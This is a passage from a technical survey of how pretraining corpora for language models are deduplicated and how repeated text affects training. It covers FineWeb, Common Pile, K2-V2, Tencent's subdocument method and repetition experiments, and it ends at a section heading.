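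Small changes in the training text or the output can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, a change that doesn't affect how a program runs. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks the match, much as a changed bridge name does on a template page.

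Other tools search by meaning. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes one that converts a user's question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the training documents with the most similar numbers. It can find paraphrases that exact matching would miss, but it will also return documents on the same topic that had no effect on the answer, so its results are weaker evidence of a connection than exact matches. *DebugLM* (2026) labels the training data so that the model can identify the source of an answer.

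### Corpora built from documented sources

Some developers avoid much of the tracing problem by collecting text only from sources whose origin and licence they can establish. The two largest such corpora are Common Corpus (7.4 terabytes) and the Common Pile (7.6 terabytes). According to *Common Corpus* (2025), supporters of the corpus included the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, and a French state project backed by the Ministry of Culture.

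Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled the corpus described in *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, parliamentary records, old books and program code. All of it is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They point out that an open licence on a whole corpus, such as the one on FineWeb, does not cover the individual documents, whose authors still hold the copyright.

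Their main difficulty was what they call license laundering, in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence that they had no right to grant. To avoid this, the team used material only when they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice, a standard form of open licence. Many notices applied only to a picture on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. They also transcribed 470,000 hours of speech from more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own openly licensed videos. They rejected OpenAlex, an index of scholarly papers, because its licence information was unreliable.

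Common Corpus includes text from OpenAlex and does not have a licence record for every document. It is almost the same size as the Common Pile but has much less English text because it covers more languages.

To test the Common Pile, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on similar amounts of largely unlicensed text. Those Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind the best models of 2026, so the result does not show that openly licensed text would be enough to train a leading model today.

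The team also compared the Common Pile with Common Corpus and two smaller open collections in a controlled experiment. The model trained on the Common Pile did substantially better than the others. Common Corpus's smaller share of English probably lowered its model's scores, since the standard tests are mostly in English.

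## How many copies to keep: FineWeb2, TxT360 and a 2026 test on boilerplate

Developers who can find every copy of a text still have to decide how many to keep. One view is that every copy after the first is waste, because it uses training computation and makes a model more likely to recite the passage. The opposing view is that copying is a sign of worth. Forty newspapers reprinted the article about Ostley Bridge because their editors thought readers would want it, and someone has kept paying to host a page that has stayed online for ten years.

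But software copies text too, and people did not choose C4's wedding passage each of the 61,036 times it appears. The number of copies alone does not distinguish between a reprinted article, a page that the crawler fetched in fifty snapshots, and a cookie notice.

### Within one snapshot or across all of them

The dispute took its present form in 2024 with FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with about 36 trillion tokens of lightly filtered text and first used MinHash to remove near-duplicate pages across the whole collection. They worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so a page from an old snapshot stayed only if it matched nothing in any later one. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall.

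The team compared versions of the corpus by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each and averaging their scores on knowledge and common-sense benchmarks. Deduplicating everything barely raised the average score compared with no deduplication, and the resulting model scored far below one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus made for the Falcon models.

The team then took a single snapshot from late 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and another on text that the procedure had thrown out, which they first deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the discarded text did better. In the samples the researchers read, the surviving text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

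The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose one good article appears in all 96 snapshots, and each snapshot also has one keyword page that appears in no other snapshot. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves 96 copies of the article and 96 keyword pages, so half of the pages are the article. Deduplicating across all the snapshots leaves one copy of the article and all 96 keyword pages.

The 2013 test, though, provides little evidence about whether an article on forty websites is better than an article on one. Its remaining pages were, by construction, the ones that no later snapshot contained, so it compares pages that lasted with pages that vanished.

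Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of near-identical pages, and that trimming clusters of fewer than about 100 pages can do harm.

They also tried four lighter ways of removing the copies that remained across snapshots. All four did worse than leaving those copies in.

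| What they kept | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| One page for each web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| One copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| One copy of each line of ten words or more, dropping pages left with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
| One copy of each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

In the first row, more than 70% of the text came from web addresses already in the corpus, so most of what remains after per-snapshot deduplication is the same pages fetched again.

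The team added quality filters instead of removing more copies, and used the 2013 snapshot to set the thresholds. They looked for features that differed between the version of that snapshot deduplicated on its own and the pages left after the full procedure. For example, pages on which no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common in the second group. Three such filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

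The team pointed out a weakness in all of these comparisons. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of the 20-trillion-token corpus. Even if 100 snapshots had been identical, with 100 copies of every page, the sample would contain each page only 1.75 times on average. The experiments could therefore measure the benefit of a better mix of pages, but not the harm of training on the same page 100 times.

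Smaller selections from FineWeb also contain copies. FineWeb-Edu consists of FineWeb's most educational pages, which a classifier chose after a language model had graded 460,000 examples. In a Hugging Face discussion of FineWeb-Edu, one user counted 324 million distinct texts among about 1.28 billion documents, or roughly four copies of each on average.

### Choosing how often to repeat a page

In October 2024, a few months after FineWeb, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) combined deduplication with deliberate repetition in *TxT360*. They deduplicated 99 snapshots together with 14 curated sources, such as court opinions and old books. Repeating some of the remaining documents then brought the corpus to more than 15 trillion tokens. They report that it beat FineWeb on several measures.

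*K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the fullest account of the method. Removing exact copies reduced the K2 team's collection from 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion. The team then grouped the near-duplicates into clusters and kept one document from each, preferring curated sources to Common Crawl and newer pages to older ones. They also recorded the size of every cluster.

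Small clusters were typically successive versions of one page, such as a staff list edited over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more usually contained disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other standard text that companies paste across many sites.

The team nevertheless repeated the documents from the largest clusters most often. The table shows how many times each document appears and what share of the K2-V2 pretraining mix came from clusters of each size. The shares cover English web pages and question-and-answer texts generated from them, which together make up 73% of the mix.

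| Copies found | Times repeated | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.8% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 25.1% |
| 6–100 | 5 | 23.9% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.41% |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | 0.009% |

The largest clusters hardly matter, even with a weight of ten, because deduplication had already reduced each to a single document. Nearly all the effect of the weights comes from pages with 2 to 100 copies.

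The mix also contains some evidence that copied pages tend to be better. The team used a separate model to pick out the cleanest 22% or so of the web pages, scoring each page's text and format but not its number of copies. Dividing the published shares by the weights suggests that about half of the text in this selection came from pages with copies, compared with about a quarter of the rest.

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) objected to fixed weights like these. They argued that heavily copied pages are generally of lower quality, so developers should repeat them less. The weights also don't transfer between languages, because a smaller body of text has smaller clusters. For this multilingual corpus, they changed their earlier practice and deduplicated each language across all 96 snapshots, but stored the size of every cluster.

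FineWeb2 tested deduplication in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Telugu. For each language it compared a model trained on text with the duplicates to one trained on text without them, using 350 billion tokens for each model. Deduplication generally helped, but the gain varied a lot between languages, and the amount of text available in a language did not predict it.

To choose how often to repeat each page, the researchers then ran their quality filters over the deduplicated text and recorded the share of pages rejected at each cluster size. For French and most other languages they checked, the filters rejected pages with no copies or the most copies more often than pages with a moderate number.

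The rejection rate for each cluster size determines how many times its pages are repeated. Pages from the size with the lowest rate appear ten times, pages from sizes with rates above the overall average appear once, and the rest fall in between. For example, if the filters reject 40% of pages overall and 20% at the best cluster size, a size with a 30% rejection rate is halfway between the two, so its pages would appear five or six times. This repetition generally improved the models, including those for languages that had gained little from deduplication.

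The method avoids hand-picked numbers, but it depends on what the filters can detect. They check for things like repeated words and a lack of punctuation, so they would treat the mistaken report of 14 cracked cables in Ostley Bridge just like a correct one. If the report had the number of copies that the method favors, the corpus would contain it ten times. Kandpal and colleagues found that ten exact copies are enough to make a model far more likely to reproduce a passage.

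Repeating well-copied pages also matters less than choosing good pages. Replying to hankcs's question on Hugging Face, *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, the TxT360 team described a preliminary test in which it trained one 8-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens from TxT360 and another on the same amount from DCLM-Baseline, which is more heavily filtered. The DCLM-Baseline model scored about 36% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, while the TxT360 model scored close to guessing. The two did about equally well on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

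### Reading common text less often

Developers can also keep every page in the corpus but train on common ones less often. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoftDedup* with a simple language model that predicts each token from the three before it. They trained it on the whole corpus, then scored each page by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, so that long pages wouldn't score lower merely for being long. A high score means the page's wording is common. They sorted the pages by score, divided them into 20 groups and sampled the most common group a tenth as often as the least common.

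They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens. Averaged over 12 tests, the model scored 36.8% on the original corpus, 37.4% on a deduplicated version and 38.6% with the common pages sampled less often. On three tests of factual recall, the new method beat deduplication on one and lost on the other two:

| Test | Original corpus | Duplicates removed | Common text sampled less |
|---|---|---|---|
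| Natural Questions | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| TriviaQA | 15.9% | 17.7% | 16.4% |
| WebQuestions | 3.3% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of deduplication, because the deduplicated version also leaves out short documents. The method also has a drawback, because it scores wording rather than copying and so would give less weight to an original report written in stock phrases, as it does to boilerplate.

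### Lines repeated inside different pages

Methods that compare whole pages miss a line that recurs on pages with different content, such as the invitation to subscribe under every *Courier* article. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, measured how much of this repeated text remains in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They removed near-duplicate pages from a corpus, split the remaining pages into lines or sentences, and counted how often each occurred.

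| Times the text occurs | Share of text, by lines | Share of text, by sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2–4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5–20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Nearly half of the text, measured by length, was in lines that occurred more than once, even though near-duplicate pages had already been removed from the corpus. The researchers read examples from each range of repeat counts. The most frequent lines were mainly templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while those with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and passages reposted from other sites. A long repeated passage was usually a template or a copy, but a short one could be a title or a common phrase that several people had written independently.

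The team wanted a rule that would keep most copies of rare repeats and few copies of common ones, and found one in a side effect of the suffix-array method. A single suffix array for a whole web corpus would take too many computing resources, so developers usually split the corpus into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. The search doesn't compare text across shards, so copies in different shards stay in the corpus.

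Suppose a line has *C* copies, each of which lands at random in one of *N* shards. If two or more copies land in the same shard, the software deletes all of them, so a copy survives only if it is alone. Any one of the other copies lands in a different shard with probability 1 − 1/*N*. There are *C* − 1 others, and all of them have to land elsewhere, so the chance that a given copy survives is

(1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1)

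Multiplying this by *C* gives the expected number of surviving copies. The team then stopped using shards, counted every line across the whole corpus, and used the formula to set the number of copies to keep. *N* became a setting that controls how fast the surviving share falls, so it no longer had to be a whole number. They chose *N* = 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/*N* equal to 0.97.

With that setting, a line with 2 copies keeps 2 × 0.97, or about 1.9. One with 20 copies keeps 20 × 0.97^19, or about 11, and one with 100 copies keeps 100 × 0.97^99, or about 5. The number kept peaks at about 12, for lines with 33 copies, and falls below one at about 170 copies.

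The team added an adjustment for length. Let *g* be the number from the formula and *L* the length of the line in characters. The number kept is

1 + (*g* − 1) × (1 − *L*/512), rounded up

For lines of 512 characters or more, and wherever the formula gives less than one, the method keeps a single copy.

| Copies in the corpus | From the formula | Kept at 128 characters | Kept at 256 characters | Kept at 512 or more |
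|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The software deletes a stretch of surplus text only if it is at least 100 characters long, so that pages don't end up full of small gaps. A 60-character invitation to subscribe, alone at the end of an article, therefore stays in the training data however often it occurs.

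Before counting, the software also replaces numbers, dates and prices with placeholders, so that pages from one template match. Two reports that differ only in whether engineers found cracks in 14 cables or 4 would then count as copies of the same line. The method keeps the copies that come first in order of document ID, regardless of which figure is right.

### What happened when Tencent kept only one copy

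Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 6.28-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu. Removing near-duplicate pages cut it to 1.01 trillion tokens, so about five-sixths of the text was surplus copies. They trained six 30-billion-parameter models, each for 295 billion tokens on a different version of the corpus.

One version kept a single copy of every line. It found repeated lines the same way as the new method, so the two differ only in how many copies they keep. The table shows two tests of factual recall, Natural Questions (made from questions people typed into Google) and TriviaQA, along with MMLU and the average over all eight benchmarks.

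| Version of FineWeb-Edu | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 25.9 | 78.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 27.7 | 77.9 | 57.7 | 51.5 |
| Pages, then repeated passages by suffix array | 28.7 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| Pages, then all but one copy of each line | 24.3 | 77.4 | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| Pages, then the new method | 28.1 | 78.9 | 59.4 | 52.9 |
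| The new method alone | 27.0 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

Keeping one copy gave the lowest score on both tests of factual recall. On Natural Questions it scored almost four points below the new method, and lower even than the version with no further deduplication. But it did well on MMLU, so the loss was not general. The average scores in the last two rows and the suffix-array row are within about 0.1 points of one another, too close to rank.

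The design of the test may account for some of the loss. The single-copy corpus had about 800 billion tokens, and the model was trained on 295 billion of them. If those were a random sample, a line with one copy left had only a 37% chance of being included, while a line with nine copies left in the new method's corpus had a chance of about 97%. Training on the whole corpus would avoid this kind of loss, so the advantage of keeping several copies could shrink.

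In FineWeb's experiments with deleting repeated lines, keeping one copy also ranked below leaving the lines alone. Both results are limited because the experiments used samples much smaller than the corpus.

Wang and colleagues ran a second test on 562 billion tokens of web pages containing computer code. The new method deleted only about a tenth of the text, yet the average score over five benchmarks rose from 38.0 to 41.4. The largest gain was on HumanEval+, a programming test, where the score rose from 51.5 to 57.1. They compared the method only with no deduplication, so the test does not show whether a simpler rule would have done as well.

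### Better extraction and line cleaning

Much of this repeated text is boilerplate that the extractor failed to remove. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they found that a model trained on text extracted with trafilatura clearly beat one trained on Common Crawl's own extracted text.

Models trained on text from the better extractors get similar scores on general tests. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on text from three of these extractors. On MMLU, the models scored 39.5% with resiliparse, 37.7% with trafilatura and 34.5% with jusText, but the researchers warn that MMLU scores are unreliable after so little training. On DCLM's own set of language tests, the three models scored between 41.2% and 42.6%.

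The gap is much larger for facts that websites put in tables. Li and colleagues mixed pages with data tables into the training text, then asked the models questions about tables from Wikipedia. The model scored 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, which usually deletes tables. A model trained without the extra pages scored 1.1%. If the *Courier* had published the bridge's closing times as a table, the choice of extractor could determine whether they appeared in any model's training text.

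Stricter extraction also leaves less text. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), from the company BluBridge, compared three extractors on the same part of a recent snapshot. Trafilatura produced 35.5 billion tokens of English and resiliparse 54.6 billion. Small models trained on equal amounts of text from each did better with trafilatura, averaging 43.3% against 40.9%. Because the amounts were equal, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing a third of the text, which would matter to a developer who needs all the data available.

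The same team compared deleting bad lines with deleting whole pages. They trained 530-million-parameter models on 10.6 billion tokens from each version. The table shows how much text was left after deduplication.

| Filtering | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.8 |
| Standard filters that reject whole pages | 23.4 billion | 44.2 |
| Page filters plus line deletion | 21.0 billion | 44.7 |
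| Fewer page filters, more line deletion | 27.2 billion | 45.5 |

The last version kept 16% more text than the standard filters and also scored higher. Part of the gain came from dropping a filter like C4's list of obscene terms, which deletes whole pages, while line deletion can remove just the offending line.

A language model can also do the cleaning. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a page and list edits, such as deleting lines 3 to 7 or replacing a broken piece of HTML. A separate program then carries out the edits, so the model never rewrites the page. The team cleaned samples of about 20 billion tokens from five web corpora and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the text before and after cleaning.

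Cleaning raised the average score over ten benchmarks for all five corpora, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. The amount of text removed did not predict the gain. Cleaning removed a third of the noisiest corpus and raised its average by 0.8 points, but it removed only 3.4% of one of the cleanest and raised its average by 1 point. An older line-cleaning method, ProX, removed 12% of FineWeb and left the average unchanged.

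Models trained on the cleaned text scored 0.5 to 2.5 points higher on SciQ, a test of science questions. On MMLU, the difference ranged from 0.4 points lower to 0.8 points higher. A model this small learns too little for MMLU to show much either way, since all the scores were between 27% and 31%, just above guessing.

Wang and colleagues trained models large enough to score near 60% on MMLU, so the effect of removing repeated lines was easier to see. After page-level deduplication, removing them raised MMLU scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points, whatever the rule for how many copies to keep. On Natural Questions, keeping several copies raised the score by up to one point, but keeping only one lowered it by more than three.

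## What repetition costs: training runs with a tenth of the text repeated

To separate the effect of copying from the quality of the pages, some researchers pick part of a corpus at random and repeat it a set number of times. They then train a model on the result and measure its held-out loss, which is its average prediction error per token on new text.

### The first controlled experiments

For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models of many sizes, up to about a billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90 billion of the tokens occurred once and the other 10 billion were repeated text, such as 1 billion tokens repeated 10 times or 10 million tokens repeated 1,000 times.

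The worst results came from cases between those two. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when about 100 million tokens, 0.1% of the data, each occurred 100 times. Its held-out loss rose nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters.

Repetition damaged a model's ability to copy from the text in front of it more than its ability to predict ordinary text. If a name appears early in a passage, a model can predict it later by looking back. The team tested this with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training text was repeats, at the most harmful number of copies, some models did no better on this test than models a third of their size trained without repeats. On ordinary text, the same amount of repetition was equivalent to making the model at most 15% smaller. After "Pot", one tiny model gave "ters" a probability below 4%, although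 "Potters" had already appeared several times in the paragraph. A similar model trained without the repeats gave it more than 97%.

One weakness of the experiment is that every model received the same 100 billion tokens, whatever its size. DeepMind's Chinchilla result, published in 2022, suggests that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Anthropic trained its models before that result was published, and its 800-million-parameter model received 125 tokens per parameter.

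### Holding the share at 10% and varying the copies

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), mostly at Stanford University, reran the experiment but gave larger models more training. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. In every run with repeats, a tenth of the tokens came from a pool of repeated documents, shuffled among documents that occurred once. The researchers set aside about 150 million tokens for testing before they chose the pool, so no test document could appear in training.

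The largest model was trained on 20 tokens for each of its 344 million parameters, or 6.88 billion tokens. A tenth of these, 688 million, were repeated text. If each repeated document occurs 10 times, that tenth contains 68.8 million tokens of distinct text, and if each occurs 1,000 times, it contains only 688,000. Both runs take the same amount of computation and devote the same share of it to repeats.

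Held-out loss was highest with about 155 copies of a pool of about 4.4 million tokens, perhaps a few thousand web pages. For the smallest model, loss was highest at around 1,400 copies of a pool of only about 50,000 tokens. In all six model sizes, as the number of copies increased, loss rose to a peak and then fell at least partway back. The peaks were broad, and the worst loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repeats.

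### Compute-equivalent loss

A rise of 3% sounds small, so the researchers converted it into wasted computation. They first trained a model of each size with no repeated text and fitted a curve to the six results. In the formula, *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and *L* is the held-out loss:

*L* = 2.365 + 664,700 × *C*^−0.317

The fitted loss stays above the first number, 2.365, however much computation goes into training, because some of every text is unpredictable. More computation reduces only the second part, and slowly. Using one and a half times as much shrinks that part by about 12%.

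The 344-million-parameter run used about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, for which the curve gives a loss of about 2.93. The worst run with repeats had a loss of about 3.01. Read backwards, the curve shows how much computation a run without repeats would need to do equally badly, and the answer is about 67% of what the real run used. The compute-equivalent loss is the remainder:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − (computation needed without repeats ÷ computation actually used) = 1 − 0.67 = 0.33

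A model with about 280 million parameters, trained on 5.6 billion tokens with no repeats, should do as well as this one did with 344 million parameters and 6.88 billion tokens. If the repeated text had only been useless, the waste would have been roughly 10%, its share of the training. The other 23 percentage points or so come from the harm the copies did to what the model learned from the rest of the text.

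| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute-equivalent loss at the worst number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 0.19 |
| 48 million | 0.96 billion | 0.19 |
| 63 million | 1.26 billion | 0.21 |
| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 3.06 billion | 0.26 |
| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 0.33 |

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern, because a curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to six points could easily be somewhat off. The largest model's figure held up when the team left out any one of the six points, but the smaller models' figures are less reliable.

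### Why the damage peaks between few and many copies

Hernandez and colleagues offered an explanation based on simple arithmetic. Their 800-million-parameter model had a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size had about 2.2. Text that a model has memorized perfectly has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its training text, at the price of predicting the other nine-tenths only as well as the smaller model would. Its average loss on the training text is then

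0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favors the trade. The held-out text contains none of the memorized documents, so its loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2.

Memorizing repeated text takes up much of a model's capacity only in the middle of the range. With 10 copies of each document, the largest Stanford model would have had to memorize 68.8 million tokens, probably too many to fit, and each document would have appeared too few times for the model to memorize it. With thousands of copies, the pool of repeated documents is so small that memorizing it takes up little of the model. With 155 copies, the pool is small enough to memorize but still large enough to use much of the model's capacity. Larger models can memorize larger pools, which would explain why repetition harms them most at fewer copies. The Anthropic team found that the damage peaked at about the point where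 the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, which fits this explanation. Neither team directly measured how much of a model's capacity the memorized text takes up.

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in linear regression, a much simpler system that predicts a number as a weighted sum of measurements. They hid some of the relevant measurements from the program, so each training example contained an error that the program could not account for. Errors in independent examples partly cancel, as they would if twenty reporters each counted the cracked cables on Ostley Bridge. Copies of one example all contain the same error, just as twenty reprints of Dana Pell's article all repeat her mistakes. If each error has a variance of 1, the sum of the errors has a variance of *r* for *r* independent examples and *r*² for *r* copies of one example.

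In the regression, a few copies add little of this shared error, and very many copies of a tiny pool distort only a few of the program's weights. The damage peaks when the pool is large enough to distort most of the weights and each example still counts heavily. The regression has no attention, layers or tokens, so the peak need not come from anything specific to language models. The researchers present it as an illustration of one possible cause, and it does not predict how large the damage will be in a real model.

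### Extrapolating to larger models

The Stanford team also fitted a formula for the most harmful number of copies, where *N* is the number of parameters:

worst number of copies = 2.31 × 10^10 × *N*^−0.96

The number of copies at which a model does worst therefore falls to about a ninth when the model is ten times as large. Extrapolated to a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 7 copies, close to the number of times the K2 team deliberately repeated some of its web pages. Beyond about 62 billion parameters it gives less than one copy, which is impossible, so the researchers describe the formula as a useful guide within the range they tested. For very large models, they conclude from it only that the amount a model can memorize seems to grow faster than the computation used to train it.

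The paper lists other limits. All the models shared one architecture and one training corpus, the repeated share was always 10%, and each setting had a single run. The 344-million-parameter model ran at only one training length.

The model sizes also include the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which hold about 85% of the parameters in the smallest model and 51% in the largest. Without these tables, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest instead of 10 times, and the most harmful number of copies falls with roughly the 0.6th power of size. On that count, the harmful range would move toward low copy numbers much more slowly as models grow.

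In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models and found that going through the whole corpus several times adds a penalty to the loss. In the simplest version of their formula, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per distinct token, so doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty.

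Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, cut this damage by about 70%. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0. The Stanford runs used 0.01, so part of the damage in those runs might have been avoidable.

Both the Anthropic and Stanford teams repeated text chosen at random, whereas developers usually repeat text they think is especially good, which changes what counts as success. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models at Apple, mostly on a small amount of German text mixed with plentiful English. The models did best on new German text when the German was repeated up to 15 or 20 times, depending on model size and the amount of German. Larger models began to overfit (to do worse on new text) after fewer repeats, but still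 ended up better at German than smaller ones.

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) also repeated mathematics, computer code, Wikipedia and medical text, and gave larger models proportionally more training. Models predicted new text from the same field best after 3 to 6 repeats, and mathematics could be repeated the most before predictions got worse. The best number of repeats rose slightly with model size. This does not contradict the Stanford result, because that study looked for the most harmful number of copies and tested models on general text.

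The same researchers also kept a field's share of the training text fixed and replaced some of that field's distinct text with repeats. Repeating the mathematics up to four times made little difference. Repeating Wikipedia twice worsened results slightly, and repeating it more worsened them a lot. Repeating the mathematics also barely changed loss on news and scientific papers, which suggests that modest repetition of good text does limited harm in other fields.

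All of these studies measure loss, which does not show what facts a model can recall. Experiments with invented biographies test recall more directly. Wang and colleagues at Tencent found that keeping several copies of a line gave better scores on factual questions than keeping one, so a corpus that is slightly worse for general prediction could still be better for recall.

### Translations as copies

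Every repeat in the Stanford runs was exact, but the copies that deduplication misses include translations and other semantic duplicates. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, suggests that semantic duplicates become more like exact copies as models improve.

The researchers compared the gradients of documents. A document's gradient is the list of adjustments to the model's parameters that the training procedure calculates from that document. If two documents have gradients that point in the same direction, training on the second mostly repeats the effect of training on the first. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for gradients that are perpendicular.

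The researchers took 1,000 English documents and made six altered versions of each. Three had superficial changes: 5% of the characters changed, 5% of the words dropped, or every other letter capitalized. The other three were machine translations into Chinese, French and German. For each model, the researchers compared the gradient of the original with those of its altered versions and of unrelated English documents.

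In the weaker models, a document's gradient was often no closer to that of its own altered version than to that of an unrelated English page, which shared only its language and writing style. In more capable models, the altered version's gradient was consistently closer. The effect also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of it in fewer steps. So a small model that reads the *Courier*'s article about Ostley Bridge and then a German translation learns largely unrelated things from the two, while a large model partly learns the same thing twice. This overlap matters for corpora that contain many machine-translated pages.

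### Searching 190 million documents for similar meanings

The researchers next asked how common semantic duplicates are in a corpus that has already been deduplicated. They ran EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that represents a text's meaning as a list of up to 768 numbers, on about 190 million documents from the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu. Then they drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbor within its sample.

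The more documents a sample contains, the closer in meaning each one should be to its nearest neighbor. If the documents were spread evenly over the space of possible meanings, the average gap between neighbors would shrink as a fixed power of the sample size. The actual gaps followed this curve up to about a million documents, but shrank much faster above 10 million.

In a corpus of 44 million documents written by a language model, the gaps began to deviate from the curve at about a tenth of the size. Machine-written text therefore seems to run out of new content sooner, although the study tested only one such corpus. The search also cannot distinguish two accounts of the same event from two pages that only share a subject.

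### Effective sample size

The two findings come together in a formula. Suppose a model trains on *n* documents that between them express *K* different meanings, all equally common. Let ρ (rho) measure how far two documents with the same meaning push the model in the same direction, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Each document has on average (*n* − 1)/*K* others that share its meaning, and each of those overlaps with it by ρ. The number of independent documents that would give an equally reliable push is

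effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

For a million documents that express 100,000 meanings, about ten documents for each, the formula gives:

| ρ | Effective number of documents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 167,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 |

Only the model differs between rows, so the same corpus can be varied enough for a weak model but repetitive for a strong one. Adding documents with the same meanings hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed *K*/ρ. Doubling the corpus to two million documents would raise the last figure only to about 105,000.

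When some meanings are far more common than others, as on the real web, the researchers define *K* as one divided by the chance that two randomly drawn documents have the same meaning. This makes *K* very sensitive to a single heavily copied text. If the 61,036 C4 pages with the wedding passage had contained nothing else, and the rest of C4's 365 million pages had all been different, *K* would have been about 33 million. Deleting those 61,036 pages would have removed less than 0.02% of the corpus and raised *K* to almost 365 million. A low *K* can therefore mean that a corpus lacks variety or just that it contains one heavily copied template.

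The training runs used exact repeats as a stand-in for semantic duplicates because the team could not train models large enough for translations to act like copies. The team built pools of between 100,000 and 100 million documents and trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from a pool, so documents could repeat. Small models did about as well as they would have on unlimited fresh text. Larger models fell further behind as they grew, especially with the smallest pools. A correction based on *K* and the amount of computation predicted the losses to within 0.8% on average. The prediction was nearly as good when the team estimated *K* only from how similar the documents were to their nearest neighbors.

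Kazdan and colleagues call exact repeats a worst case. Translations and paraphrases probably do less harm, because a translation also teaches a model something about the other language and a paraphrase shows it another way to put the same fact. They show that semantic duplicates push a model in more similar directions the larger it is, but they do not measure how much worse a large model becomes after training on them.

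## Useful facts among junk: the synthetic biography experiments

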